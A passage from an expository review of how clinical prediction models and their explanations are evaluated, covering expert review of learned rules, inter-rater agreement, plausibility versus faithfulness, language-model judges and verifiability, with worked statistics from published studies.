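3. The researchers rank the rules twice, once by the actual death rate and once by the clinicians' average answer. The gap between a rule's two ranks measures how far the clinicians and the data disagree.
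4. They divide the gap by the standard deviation of the clinicians' answers. A gap counts for more when the clinicians agree with one another.
5. They refit the model. It either drops the rules with the largest gaps (the "hard" version) or gives them less weight (the "soft" version).

In the soft version, the refitting minimizes the prediction error plus a penalty on the weight $c_k$ of each rule:

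$$\lambda \sum_k \left(1 + \gamma\,\frac{|\Delta_k|}{s_k + 4\,s_{\max}}\right) c_k^2$$

Here $\Delta_k$ is the gap in ranks for rule *k*, $s_k$ is the standard deviation of the answers, and $s_{\max}$ is the largest standard deviation among all rules. The clinicians have no influence when γ = 0, and their influence grows with γ. The term $4 s_{\max}$ prevents a division by zero when all clinicians give the same answer. Because of this term, disagreement among clinicians can reduce the extra penalty by at most 20%, so this version makes little use of step 4.

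Comparing ranks can't reveal that the clinicians overestimate the risk of every group by the same amount, because the ranks stay the same. A large gap in rank may also correspond to a small difference in risk, because rules with almost the same death rate can be many places apart.

### What the disagreements revealed in Boston

The clinicians' answers generally agreed with the data. When Gennatas and colleagues sorted the rules into five groups by those answers, the actual death rate rose from each group to the next. The team then examined the rules on which the clinicians and the data disagreed most.

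One of these rules covered patients with very low scores on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures how responsive a patient is. Fewer of these patients died than the clinicians expected. This was because the hospital's database recorded the lowest possible score for patients on a breathing tube, since nobody could test their responses. Among patients with a score below 8 and no tube, 28% died, compared with 19% of patients with a tube.

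Other rules contained the oxygen ratio, which compares the oxygen in a patient's blood with the oxygen in the air they receive. A high ratio is a good sign, but these rules linked it to more deaths than the clinicians expected. The ratio was missing for 54% of patients, and the researchers had filled the gaps with the average, 332.6. The thresholds in the rules, 336.7 and 342.3, were just above that average, so the rules covered only patients with a measured ratio. Most of those patients had a breathing tube. Among patients above the lower threshold, 4.6% of those without a tube died, which matches what the clinicians expected, compared with 13% of those with one.

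A random forest that predicted death was using the oxygen ratio to detect the breathing tube. The error came to light because clinicians had to say whether a particular group's risk was higher or lower. Comparing importance lists, as a doctor might with SHAP values, would have suggested that the model and the clinicians assessed risk in the same way, because the ratio was the most important variable for both the model and the clinicians' own answers.

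Some disagreements came from the clinicians' errors. They overestimated the risk of patients over 80 whose other measurements were good, and they underestimated the danger of high urea and high bilirubin, which earlier research had linked to death. The penalty in step 5 does not distinguish these cases from errors in the data, so it also reduces the weight of rules that the clinicians misjudged.

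Gennatas and colleagues found that dropping the most disputed rules improved performance on two datasets that differed from the training data, although it reduced performance on held-out patients from the original data. One dataset covered the same patients after the database's maintainers had recoded some variables, and the other covered new patients from the following four years. Keeping only the 53 least disputed rules made the model worse again. Models with only the less disputed rules reached their best performance with about 400 training patients, while models with all the rules needed about 800. All the patients came from one hospital, so the study provides little evidence on whether the gain would carry over to another.

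### Taking children off the ventilator

*Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness* (Digitale, Franzon and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to children on ventilators. The model predicts whether a child will be off the breathing tube 12 hours later, without needing it again within 48 hours. The researchers trained it on patients from one children's intensive care unit, then tested it on later patients from that unit and on patients from a second unit in the same health system. The data covered 1,436 intubations.

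RuleFit selected 46 rules, and 25 clinicians judged them: 12 attending physicians, seven fellows, four nurses and two respiratory therapists. Their average answers explained 66% of the variation in actual success rates between the groups (R-squared 0.66). This directly measures the plausibility of the whole rule set, without a cut-off between acceptable and unacceptable rules.

Some of the most disputed rules show how dividing by the standard deviation works. Rank 1 means the lowest chance of success and rank 46 the highest.

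| Group of children | Rank in data | Rank by clinicians | Gap | Standard deviation | Gap divided by it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the tube for 12 hours, slightly less sedated than average | 1 | 43 | −42 | 0.65 | −65.1 |
| Low airway pressure, very low coma score | 30 | 4 | 26 | 0.69 | 37.7 |
| High oxygen setting on the ventilator | 22 | 13 | 9 | 0.29 | 31.2 |
| On the tube for two weeks or more, low ventilator pressure | 26 | 8 | 18 | 0.82 | 22.0 |

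The gap for the high oxygen setting is half as large as the gap for the two-week group, but it deserves more weight because nearly all the clinicians agreed on it.

The training data contained no successful extubations in the 12-hour group, but the clinicians thought the chance of success was better than average. They may have been partly right, since the success rate in this group was 20% among the later patients and 40% in the second unit. Digitale and colleagues think the wording may have misled the clinicians. A clinician could take "12 hours on the tube" to mean a child who was ready to come off early, but most children at that point had days left on it.

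Another problem is that the clinicians estimated the chance that an extubation would succeed, whereas the data recorded whether a successful extubation had happened, and in most cases nobody had attempted one. The paper acknowledges that the model mostly predicts when clinicians choose to remove the tube.

| Model | AUROC, first unit | AUROC, second unit | Gain in second unit (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
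| RuleFit alone | 0.817 | 0.791 | |
| Disputed rules penalized | 0.812 | 0.796 | 0.005 (−0.002 to 0.011) |
| 1 rule dropped | 0.814 | 0.797 | 0.006 (0.001 to 0.011) |
| 3 rules dropped | 0.814 | 0.799 | 0.007 (0.002 to 0.013) |
| 5 rules dropped | 0.813 | 0.797 | 0.006 (0.0004 to 0.012) |
| 11 rules dropped | 0.808 | 0.796 | 0.004 (−0.002 to 0.011) |

The expert input slightly lowered performance in the unit that supplied the training data and slightly raised it in the other. Digitale and colleagues call the differences small and unlikely to matter clinically. Most of the gain came from dropping one rule, the one about the 12-hour group. The team had no separate data for choosing among the seven versions they tried, so the best version is the one that did best on the test patients. Some of the gain could also come from refitting the weights, because the team used a different kind of regression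 from the one RuleFit had used, and the main results do not include a refitted model without the clinicians' answers.

### What a rule costs in expert time

The median clinician in the children's study finished the survey in 19.9 minutes. With 46 rules, that is

$$\frac{19.9 \times 60}{46} \approx 26 \text{ seconds per rule.}$$

Clinicians in the Boston study took an average of 41 minutes to check 126 rules, or about 20 seconds per rule. The panel of 15 spent about ten hours in total, compared with roughly eight hours for a panel of 25 clinicians at 20 minutes each. Each Boston clinician received $100, so the check cost $1,500 in fees. Asking clinicians to go through 24,508 cases would not have been feasible.

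The time experts need to check rules rises in proportion to the number of rules, so that number matters in practice. Gennatas and colleagues suspect that their model would have improved if the clinicians had judged all 2,000 candidate rules. At 20 seconds each, that would take each clinician about 11 hours. At 26 seconds a rule, the set of 1,152 rules that Vilone and Longo's team extracted from the income data would take more than eight hours, and the nine-rule alternative about four minutes. The real difference would be larger, because the rules in the big set were also much longer.

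An expert who answers in 20 to 26 seconds is giving a first impression. That is enough time to compare four or five values with those of the population, but not to look anything up or notice that a phrase like "hours intubated" can be read two ways.

### An intensive care alarm with 180 rules

In *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave experts a much larger part in building the model. Their system uses second-by-second readings from bedside monitors to warn of dangerously low blood pressure or blood oxygen in the next three hours. They trained it on patients at a hospital in Guangzhou and also tested it on patients in Boston.

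A random forest supplied 3,198 rules, a regression reduced them to 389, and the expert review left 180. The F1 score on the Guangzhou test patients rose from 0.48 for the forest to 0.52 for 389 rules and 0.56 for 180. F1 combines precision *P*, the share of alarms that are right, with sensitivity *S*, the share of events that the system catches:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PS}{P+S}$$

In the first round, three clinicians independently scored each of the 389 rules as 1 (poor match with clinical knowledge), 2 (needs refinement) or 3 (strong match). The team removed a rule if its average score was 1 and its accuracy was in the lowest third. In the second round, for each of the remaining 180 rules, 15 experts saw the patients for whom the rule had raised an alarm, with the values of 40 features and the raw signals from the previous three hours. They added or changed conditions by majority vote, and the team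 then searched again for the best thresholds.

Removing the lowest third of the 389 rules cannot by itself explain why only 180 remained, because that would exclude only about 130 and leave at least 259. The paper also mentions excluding rules that required the same vital sign to rise and fall, but it does not give a count.

The paper also describes choosing the forest's settings, such as the number and depth of its trees, by their results on the Guangzhou test patients. The internal scores for the forest and the rules that came from it are therefore probably too high. The experts saw only training data. It is also unclear how much of the last improvement, from 0.52 to 0.56, came from the experts, because the same stage included the new search for thresholds. A control version with new thresholds and no expert changes would have helped separate the two effects.

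The Boston test is fairer because those patients played no part in training or tuning. The 180 rules had an F1 of 0.53 there, against 0.48 for the best version of the forest. They caught 1,045 of 2,529 events, slightly fewer than the forest's 1,109, and their median warning came 20 minutes before the event, compared with 40 for the forest. The rules scored higher because they raised fewer false alarms. Wang and colleagues suggest that the experts' caution made the system conservative. That might suit a unit with too many alarms better than one that needs time to prepare.

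The rules are also long, averaging 8.9 conditions. On the screen, the system replaces the rules with nine short descriptions, such as "heart rate increase with blood pressure decrease", and shows the conditions in a separate panel. A doctor who finds the short description plausible has checked only part of what triggered the alarm.

The paper doesn't report how long the experts spent. At 26 seconds per rule, the first round would have taken each clinician almost three hours. The second round required far more work on each rule. At an assumed five minutes per rule, it would have taken each of the 15 experts 15 hours.

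### Sensible rules that predict badly

Trojan, Laurenzi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an early warning system for monitoring of cancer patients*, tried to predict unplanned hospital visits from the symptoms that 214 cancer patients recorded in a phone app. Only about 1% of the diary days fell on or shortly before such a visit. The rule learner produced seven rules, and two oncologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, reviewed them. They found all seven easy to understand and six both reasonable and useful.

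An earlier run of the same learner had raised 128 alarms on test patients, of which six were right, a precision of 5%. The alarms covered six of the 32 critical days, or 19%. Trojan and colleagues counted a missed critical day as ten times as bad as a false alarm. This gives the rules a total penalty of 122 + 26 × 10 = 382, compared with 320 for never raising an alarm. The penalties would be equal only if a miss were about 20 times as bad as a false alarm (122 divided by 6).

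The oncologists saw each rule's performance figures and still accepted six of the seven, possibly because they had improvements in mind. For the rules involving pain or fever, they proposed a blood test for infection before anyone called the patient in. The team could test only one of the experts' changes on its data, a condition added to one rule. The change raised the rule's precision but lowered the number of visits it caught.

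Before using any machine learning, the team had also asked an expert to list combinations of symptoms that should trigger a warning, such as fever, fatigue, joint pain and cough together. These expert-written conditions were plausible by definition, but they detected no events. Part of the reason may be how the team converted phrases like "strong diarrhea" into numerical thresholds.

Expert selection seems to have worked much better in Dipaola, Gatti and colleagues (2023), *A Hybrid Model for 30-Day Syncope Prognosis Prediction in the Emergency Department*, where two specialists chose 20 rules about patients who had fainted. Adding these rules to a boosted-tree model raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.81. But the researchers had mined the candidate rules from all 266 patients, including those they later used to test the model. The specialists were choosing among rules that already fitted the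 test patients, so the improvement is weak evidence for the value of their judgment.

### Written protocols in place of experts

Sirocchi, Suffian and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluating Machine Learning Models against Clinical Protocols for Enhanced Interpretability* that clinicians rely on established protocols, many of which are already written as rules. Because these protocols record expert knowledge, a computer can compare a model with them in moments, for any number of rules, without paying experts to review it.

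Comparing a model with the existing protocol can reveal new mistakes that overall accuracy hides. Suppose the protocol is right about 880 of 1,000 patients and the model about 920. The model might correct 90 of the protocol's 120 mistakes but make 50 new ones on patients the protocol got right. Doctors would find those 50 mistakes hard to defend, because the old rules would have avoided them. A hospital should therefore ask for the number of new mistakes as well as the net gain of 40.

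But a protocol can be out of date, and a model that always agrees with it adds nothing. Agreement with a protocol is a form of fidelity, as it was for the triage rules.

Some decisions have no agreed protocol. Digitale and colleagues chose extubation partly because specialists have not settled on guidelines for critically ill children. In one study their paper cites, doctors removed the tube from only 66% of the children who passed the usual breathing test. Without a protocol, researchers have to go back to asking clinicians.

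### What researchers usually measure

*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) collected 82 studies in which people evaluated explanations from a working AI system. According to the review, most papers in the field measure how well users understand an explanation, how much they trust the system and how well they perform with it. These three measures do not include agreement with medical knowledge.

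Of the 274 healthcare papers that reached the last stage of selection, the review excluded 84 for having no evaluation with users, 39 for not evaluating the explanation itself, and 18 for using unsuitable participants, such as people without medical training for a task about breast cancer. The search terms favored papers with user studies, so evaluations with suitable experts are probably even rarer in the field as a whole.

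Ratings of displays are quick to collect but easy to misread. In *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines*, Hossain, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a heart disease model with explanations in the form of SHAP values, LIME weights and counterfactuals (changes to the patient's values that would change the prediction). If ten clinicians were to rate these displays and eight called one useful, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all clinicians who would find it useful would run from 44% to 97%.

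One of the paper's counterfactuals is that lowering cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would lower the predicted risk. A cardiologist could rate this highly because it resembles treatment advice. But the main model learned from only 303 patients' records, and like the Zurich system it learned correlations, not the effects of treatment. The question about subgroups could test part of this. A clinician would see the typical values of the patients with lower cholesterol and estimate their risk before finding out whether the estimate matches the data.

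## What expert approval does and does not show

A cardiologist who likes the advice to lower cholesterol has not tested the model that produced it. Researchers still often treat this kind of approval as a reason to trust a model, or to prefer one explanation method over another. Doing so relies on four assumptions:

1. Experts agree with one another, so a small panel can stand in for the profession.
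2. They judge what an explanation claims, and not how well someone has worded it.
3. An explanation they approve describes how the model actually reached its prediction.
4. A model that works in the way described makes predictions that are safe to act on.

Published studies give reasons to doubt all four.

### How much experts agree

Suppose two doctors each judge the same 100 explanations as plausible or implausible.

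| | Doctor B: plausible | Doctor B: implausible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A: plausible | 74 | 16 | 90 |
| Doctor A: implausible | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They give the same answer for 78 explanations, and the average plausibility score is 85%. But both doctors answer "plausible" most of the time, so they would often match even without reading the explanations. If doctor A accepted a random 90% and doctor B a random 80%, both would accept 72% and both would reject 2%, so they would agree on 74%. Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with this chance agreement $p_e$:

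$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.78 - 0.74}{1 - 0.74} = 0.15$$

If each doctor had accepted 50 of the 100 explanations and they had matched on 78, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.56. So a low kappa can mean that the doctors judge differently, or that nearly all the explanations deserve the same answer. Readers need the full table of both doctors' answers to tell which.

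Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to more than two raters. Observed agreement is the share of rater pairs who give the same answer, averaged over all items. Chance agreement is the sum of the squares of each answer's share of all ratings.

*Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measures agreement among four specialists, each with at least ten years' experience. The researchers trained neural networks on 48-hour intensive care records. Their method finds patterns inside a network that recur across patients, such as creatinine and urea rising together over half a day. A language model names each pattern, for example "Progressive AKI" (acute kidney injury), and uses the most important ones to write a paragraph explaining a patient's predicted risk of death. For comparison, it also writes a paragraph from the single measurements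 that a standard method, Integrated Gradients, ranks highest.

The specialists compared the two paragraphs for each of 50 intensive care stays and could call a tie. The table gives the majority vote. It also gives how often pairs of specialists agreed, calculated from the published kappas and each specialist's totals.

| Question | Patterns / measurements / tie | Pairs who matched | Expected by chance | Fleiss's kappa |
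|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which identifies clinical concepts better? | 39 / 4 / 7 | 53% | 51% | 0.04 |
| Which is more useful for deciding what to do next? | 23 / 9 / 18 | 48% | 36% | 0.18 |
| Which is more faithful to the analysis behind it? | 4 / 4 / 42 | 36% | 40% | −0.06 |

Yeo and colleagues attribute the specialists' disagreement to the difficulty of the task, the small differences between many of the paragraphs, and the specialists' own habits. On the question about faithfulness, one specialist called a tie 45 times and another never did. The researchers therefore treat the overall preferences, not agreement on individual cases, as their main result.

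They also point out that when two specialists both picked a side on the question about concepts, they picked the same side 68% of the time. But all four specialists mostly preferred the patterns, so they would have matched about 64% of the time even if each had picked sides at their usual rate without looking at the patient.

The 39-to-4 vote is good evidence that these specialists prefer one kind of paragraph. It doesn't show which individual explanations are good, so a hospital could not rely on one specialist's ratings to screen them.

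Experts outside medicine also disagree when they rate explanations. In *Hierarchical Causal Abduction*, Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif (2026) asked four control engineers, a mathematician and two psychologists to rate explanations of automatic control systems for a greenhouse, a building and a chemical plant. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa but can treat ratings of 4 and 5 as closer than ratings of 1 and 5. Alpha was 0.26 for clarity, 0.12 for accuracy and 0.14 for trust.

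Naagarajan and colleagues argue that experts can disagree about how good an explanation is and still agree on which of two is better. When they asked which explanation better identified the root cause, 68% of answers favored their method over LIME. But this majority does not require raters to agree on particular cases more often than chance. Two raters who each picked that method at random 68% of the time would match in 56% of cases, with a kappa of zero. The specialists in Yeo's study also compared explanations side by side and still did not agree.

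Discussion can raise agreement among experts, as it did for the three physicians in Catalonia, but their answers are then no longer independent. Expert-augmented machine learning instead collects each expert's answers separately and gives a disputed rule more weight when those answers vary.

### Wording, drafts and the choice of raters

Yeo and colleagues tested how much the names of the patterns mattered, using a language model, GPT-4o, instead of the specialists to compare the paragraphs. With the names, GPT-4o preferred the patterns to the single measurements by 33 to 15. Without the names and their short descriptions, the score was 24 to 23, although the variables, time windows and weights were the same.

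A language model then grouped the single measurements into concepts and described them in its own words. This version beat the named patterns by 39 to 11. The preference seems to have depended mostly on which version had a good clinical summary. The names carry some information, because the language model chose them after seeing records from many patients. But changing a method's wording can change its score even when its explanation of the model stays the same.

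Raters can also drift toward an answer they have already seen. Gennatas and colleagues avoided this by hiding the actual death rate from their clinicians. Kamalov (2026) could not fully avoid it in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, which studies a model that predicts whether patients with mild cognitive impairment will develop Alzheimer's dementia within three years. Language models turn the model's output into short reports for a memory clinic.

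The plan was for two people to annotate 200 reports and for two physicians to rate 50. Instead, a language model, Claude Fable 5.1, annotated 50 reports, and one physician checked and confirmed all 50 without changes. Kamalov admits that this is weaker evidence than two independent annotators would provide, since it is easier to agree with a draft than to reach the same answer from scratch.

Many of the annotations were factual, such as whether a report mentioned that a scan was missing, and a careful physician might well confirm them all. But each draft also included a rating of the report's usefulness from 1 to 5, and two people rating 50 reports separately would almost certainly differ on some of them. The physician's confirmation therefore suggests that the draft had no glaring errors, but it doesn't replace an independent rating.

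The choice of raters matters too. *Holistic AI in Medicine; improved performance and explainability* (Petridis, Margaritis and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model explains predictions such as fluid around the lungs or death within 48 hours. The paper compares the system's automatic ratings with what it calls human expert annotations. According to its statement of contributions, the annotators were two of its authors, both from an operations research center. The neurologist who had worked on Pazzani's dementia project also gave its rules much higher ratings than the outsider did.

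### Plausible is not the same as faithful

In *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, all at the FDA, propose a framework for assessing explanations in medical devices. The framework separates plausibility (agreement with experts) from fidelity (agreement with the model).

In their example, a flawed classifier tells sick patients from healthy ones by patient information in the background of an image. A heatmap that highlights the background would have high fidelity, because the classifier uses the background, but low plausibility, because a radiologist would expect it to highlight the tumor. A heatmap that highlighted the tumor would match the radiologist's expectation but hide the flaw.

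Lago and colleagues recommend testing whether explanations are consistent, then whether they are plausible, then whether they are faithful, and only then asking doctors whether they are useful. This order saves the doctors' time. But a developer who followed it strictly would discard the background heatmap as implausible before testing its faithfulness, even though that heatmap exposes the model's flaw. Testing faithfulness first would avoid this. In one test they describe, the developer scrambles the model's learned parameters and produces the explanation again. If the explanation barely changes, it wasn't describing what the model had learned.

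Yeo and colleagues found mismatches between fidelity and plausibility in both directions. They measured fidelity by removing the measurements that a method ranked highest and recording how much the prediction changed. They measured plausibility by checking whether the method gave high ranks to measurements that count as abnormal in SOFA, a standard score for organ failure. They concede that SOFA is a crude substitute for clinical judgment.

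For one network, which predicted readmission on MIMIC-IV, Dynamask was the most faithful method. It scored 0.116 for fidelity, compared with 0.006 for a random ranking, but 0.52 for plausibility, where 0.5 is chance. WinIT was the most plausible method, at 0.61, but its fidelity was only 0.021.

Making explanations easier to read can reduce their fidelity. Yeo and colleagues trained their method to keep each pattern within one organ system. The share of patterns with at least two variables from the same system rose from 37% to 92%, but the fidelity score on the task used for this test fell from 0.184 to 0.149.

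### Fidelity measures that disagree

Adding a fidelity test to expert review doesn't settle the matter, because the result depends on the test. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that any two of three common measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders:

- Comprehensiveness is how far the prediction falls when one removes the variables that the explanation names. Higher is better.
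- Sufficiency is how far the prediction falls when one keeps only those variables. Lower is better.
- Infidelity is the average squared difference between the change that the explanation's weights imply and the change that actually occurs when one alters the inputs. Lower is better.

An invented model shows how this happens. It starts from a risk of 0.10 and adds 0.40 once if creatinine, urea or both are high, since each is a sign of failing kidneys. It adds 0.10 for fast breathing, so a patient with all three findings has a risk of 0.60.

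Explanation A consists of the Shapley values, which are 0.20 for creatinine, 0.20 for urea and 0.10 for breathing. Explanation B gives 0.10 to breathing and zero to creatinine and urea. We compute comprehensiveness and sufficiency using only the variable with the largest weight. In A, creatinine and urea tie, and either gives the same result.

| Measure | Explanation A | Explanation B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
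| Comprehensiveness | 0.00 | 0.10 | B |
| Sufficiency | 0.10 | 0.40 | A |
| Infidelity, removing one variable at a time | 0.027 | 0.000 | B |
| Infidelity, removing two at a time | 0.027 | 0.053 | A |

A doctor would reject explanation B because it leaves out the kidneys, which account for most of the risk. It still scores better on two of the four rows. Removing creatinine alone changes nothing as long as urea is still high, so removing one variable at a time makes both seem unimportant. Real hospital data contain many such pairs of related measurements.

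Shanklin and colleagues argue that these measures test different claims, rather than giving noisy readings of a single quantity, because a list of important variables does not specify what "important" means. The right measure depends on what people will use the explanation for. A doctor needs comprehensiveness to check whether the alarm would have sounded without the high creatinine, and sufficiency to check whether the creatinine is enough to set it off. Their detailed case concerns letters explaining why a bank refused credit, so nobody has yet worked out in the same detail which measure suits which clinical decision.

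An explanation can also be plausible and match the model's arithmetic but still give weight to test results that the model never received. Kamalov's dementia model uses brain scans, spinal fluid tests and a genetic test, and many patients lack some of these. When a test is missing, the software either fills the gap or marks the result as missing, and the model responds to that input. To measure the effect on explanations, Kamalov took 307 patients who had every test result and hid some of the results from the model. Across five ways of handling the gaps, 12% to 23% of the total weight in the explanations went to the hidden tests. With four tests hidden, the share was 28% to 45%.

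The amyloid scan, which shows a protein that builds up in Alzheimer's disease, received the most weight of this kind. A memory specialist would expect amyloid to be on the list, so would not find it suspicious. Some of the weight may be legitimate, because it can be informative that nobody ordered a test. Kamalov could not separate the legitimate weight from weight on invented values.

### The asthma rule

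An accurate rule can be dangerous. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes the best-known case. In the 1990s, a large US project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat low-risk patients at home. Neural networks predicted best, with an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

The project also tried a method that learned rules, one of which was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The doctors thought this was wrong, since asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. But the rule was true of the data, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

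Suppose that 5 in 100 of these patients die with intensive care and that 20 in 100 would die at home. A model that gives them a 5% risk will be accurate in tests on past patients, because those patients received intensive care. If a hospital then treats them at home because 5% is low, four times as many will die.

The researchers decided not to use the neural network on patients. It had presumably learned the same pattern about asthma, which they could have corrected, but they were more worried about similar patterns that no readable rule had revealed. Caruana and colleagues later trained an additive model on the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. It was about as accurate as the best black-box models, and its curves showed the asthma effect again. They also showed lower risk for patients with a history of chest pain, who may get treatment sooner. Experts can delete or redraw such curves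 before anyone uses the model.

Experts reviewing rules are much better at catching a strange condition than a missing one. The doctors in the 1990s noticed the problem because the rules linked asthma to lower risk. If intensive care had only canceled out the extra danger of asthma, the model would have given asthma no weight, and the rules would not have mentioned it. A panel would probably have approved those rules, even though sending asthma patients home would still have been dangerous.

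Experts may also reject true findings because they are new. Still, their opinion carries information about accuracy. The thesis *A comparison and analysis of explainable clinical decision making* compares readable and black-box models that predict outcomes in intensive care, and uses a panel of clinicians to validate the results. The models that predicted better gave more priority to clinically relevant variables. But this pattern holds across whole models, and a new medical discovery would be an exception to it.

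Suppose a rule learner produces 100 rules. Eighty match what doctors already know, ten are real but unknown, and ten only reflect how hospitals treat or record patients, like the asthma rule. A panel that accepts only rules that look familiar will reject the last 20, losing the discoveries along with the misleading rules. The two kinds look equally odd to a doctor, but researchers can tell them apart by checking the records, so a disputed rule is worth investigating before anyone drops it. For asthma, a researcher could have looked up how often those patients went to intensive care, much as Gennatas and colleagues traced a strange rule to the breathing tube.

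### Language models as judges

Because doctors' time is expensive, several teams now have language models rate explanations. Petridis and colleagues first prompt the model to list possible faults in an explanation, then prompt it to assign scores from 1 to 5 using that list as a checklist. They compared its scores with the two authors' scores on 50 explanations for each of two tasks.

For fluid around the lungs, the model's average score for factual correctness was 4.20, compared with 4.26 and 3.96 for the two annotators. For death within 48 hours, the model averaged 3.36, lower than both annotators (3.64 and 3.70). The team considered this strong alignment and used the model to rate 1,000 explanations.

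Two raters can give the same average score and disagree about every explanation. In the study by Yeo and colleagues, GPT-4o's ratings favored the same method as the specialists' overall, but on individual cases its average kappa with them was −0.03 for concepts, −0.01 for usefulness and 0.08 for faithfulness. Petridis and colleagues compare averages and the spread of scores, which can't reveal this kind of disagreement. The specialists hardly agreed with each other either, so there was no clear standard for judging GPT-4o's ratings.

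Language models seem more useful for questions that have a right answer. Kamalov needed to know whether the dementia reports correctly stated which findings raised or lowered the predicted risk. One can check this against the table of weights given to the report's writer. This tests whether the prose matches the weights, but not whether the weights match the model.

A rule-based program found 120 claims about the direction or ranking of findings in a sample of reports, and a language model found 8,615 about direction alone. Of the 50 reports the physician reviewed, 27 contained a wrong direction or a factual mistake about the patient, and the program caught none of them.

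Using the language model as judge instead of the program changed one of the study's conclusions. The program rated almost all statements of direction correct when the writer had to revise any claim that failed a check. The language model rated about 87% correct without this step and 88% with it, a difference that could easily be chance.

Kamalov tested the judge by hiding 24 of the physician-reviewed reports among those it had to score. In 92% of cases, the judge agreed with the reviewed annotations on whether the report contained an error of this kind (kappa 0.82). But Claude Fable 5.1 had drafted those annotations and was also one of the two models that served as judge.

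The 50 reviewed reports all came from small open-weight models. The two judges, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, also scored reports by Claude Sonnet 5.5 and found two wrong directions in 4,228 claims. A larger model probably makes fewer mistakes, but the judges came from the same developer as Sonnet, and no physician reviewed any of its reports. The judges agreed almost perfectly on the 100 reports that both scored, with a kappa of 0.98. Kamalov rightly takes this as a sign that the measurement is reproducible, but it doesn't show that the judges' scores are correct.

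## Whether an explanation lets a clinician catch a wrong prediction

Experts who rate an explanation judge whether it fits existing medical knowledge, but a doctor on a ward has to find out whether the prediction for a particular patient is wrong. An explanation is verifiable to the extent that it helps an expert do that.

Almost any panel would find the rule about high lactate and low blood pressure plausible, because it describes a patient in shock. But the doctor sees the same rule for the 20 covered patients who stay well as for the 60 who deteriorate, so it can't help the doctor catch the wrong predictions.

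### Checking has to be cheaper than starting again

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only as far as it helps people verify the AI's answer. Its standard is complementary performance, meaning that a person working with an AI does better than either alone.

Their clearest example is a maze. An AI system predicts whether a path leads from the entrance to the exit, and explains a "yes" by drawing the path. A person can then trace the path in seconds to see whether it runs through a wall, instead of having to trust the prediction or solve the maze. A valid path confirms the "yes", but an invalid one doesn't prove that there is no valid path.

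One can put the argument about cost into a formula. Let *t* be the time a doctor needs to assess a patient from scratch, *c* the time needed to check a prediction, and *p* the probability that the prediction is right. If the check is reliable, a doctor who checks first and starts again only after finding a mistake spends on average

$$c + (1-p)\,t, \quad\text{which is less than } t \text{ only if } c < p\,t.$$

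If an assessment takes ten minutes and the model is right 80% of the time, checking has to take less than eight minutes to save time. A one-minute check would reduce the average to three minutes.

Even a poor model can be useful if people can reliably check its predictions. Fok and Weld imagine a person who classifies 80% of images correctly and an AI that classifies only 10% correctly. If the explanations always let the person tell when the AI is right, the two together classify 82% correctly.

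Real checks are less reliable. Let *h* be the share of patients the doctor gets right alone, *s* the share of wrong predictions the doctor rejects, and *r* the share of right predictions the doctor rejects by mistake. If the doctor reassesses every rejected case from scratch, the share of correct decisions is

$$p(1-r) + p\,r\,h + (1-p)\,s\,h,$$

and this beats the model's own accuracy *p* only if

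$$\frac{s}{r} > \frac{p\,(1-h)}{(1-p)\,h}.$$

If a doctor is right 75% of the time and a model 80% of the time, the threshold is 1.3, meaning the doctor has to reject wrong predictions at least 1.3 times as often as right ones. If the model is right 92% of the time, the threshold is 3.8. This assumes that the doctor is as accurate on the patients the model gets wrong as on the others, which is probably optimistic because those patients tend to be the hard ones.

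### How strong the argument is

Fok and Weld support their claim with 29 comparisons from earlier studies. In 21 of them, people given AI explanations did not outperform both unaided people and the AI alone, and Fok and Weld judge that none of those explanations let people verify the AI's prediction. In five, the explanations did let people verify it, and people with the AI did better than either alone. In the remaining three, people given explanations also did better than either alone, but so did people who saw only the AI's prediction and confidence.

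This pattern may be too neat. Fok and Weld decided which explanations allow verification after the studies' results were public, so knowing the results may have influenced them. The five successes came from a maze and four kinds of question answering. Only one of the 29 comparisons was clinical, a study of sepsis treatment, and it was among the 21 failures.

They do make testable predictions. Suppose a maze has three exits and the AI recommends one as the nearest. They expect that drawing the path to that exit won't help, because the person still has to find the other two paths to compare. Drawing the shortest path to each exit should help. A comparable medical system would show the evidence for each of three possible diagnoses, not only for the one it ranks first.

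Explanations can also help by exposing an obvious flaw, such as when a lung cancer model highlights something outside the lung. Fok and Weld accept this but expect it to be rare, since a model can make a bad prediction for a credible reason. A prediction can be right even though its explanation is wrong. A doctor who spots the bad explanation still has to assess the patient from scratch and saves no time.

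Another objection is that explanations should be faithful to the model whether or not anyone can check them. Fok and Weld reply that faithfulness matters less for a single decision. They consider a made-up justification that lets someone confirm the answer more useful than an accurate list of a thousand weights. This seems right for the maze, but much less so for a hospital that will use the model for years. Fok and Weld also exclude debugging and audits from their argument.

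The biggest difficulty for medicine is that many predictions are about the future. A scan or a blood test may settle a diagnosis, but nobody can confirm today that a patient will deteriorate within 48 hours. For a prognosis, a doctor can only check whether the inputs are correct, whether the patient resembles those the model learned from, and whether the model leaves out something important.

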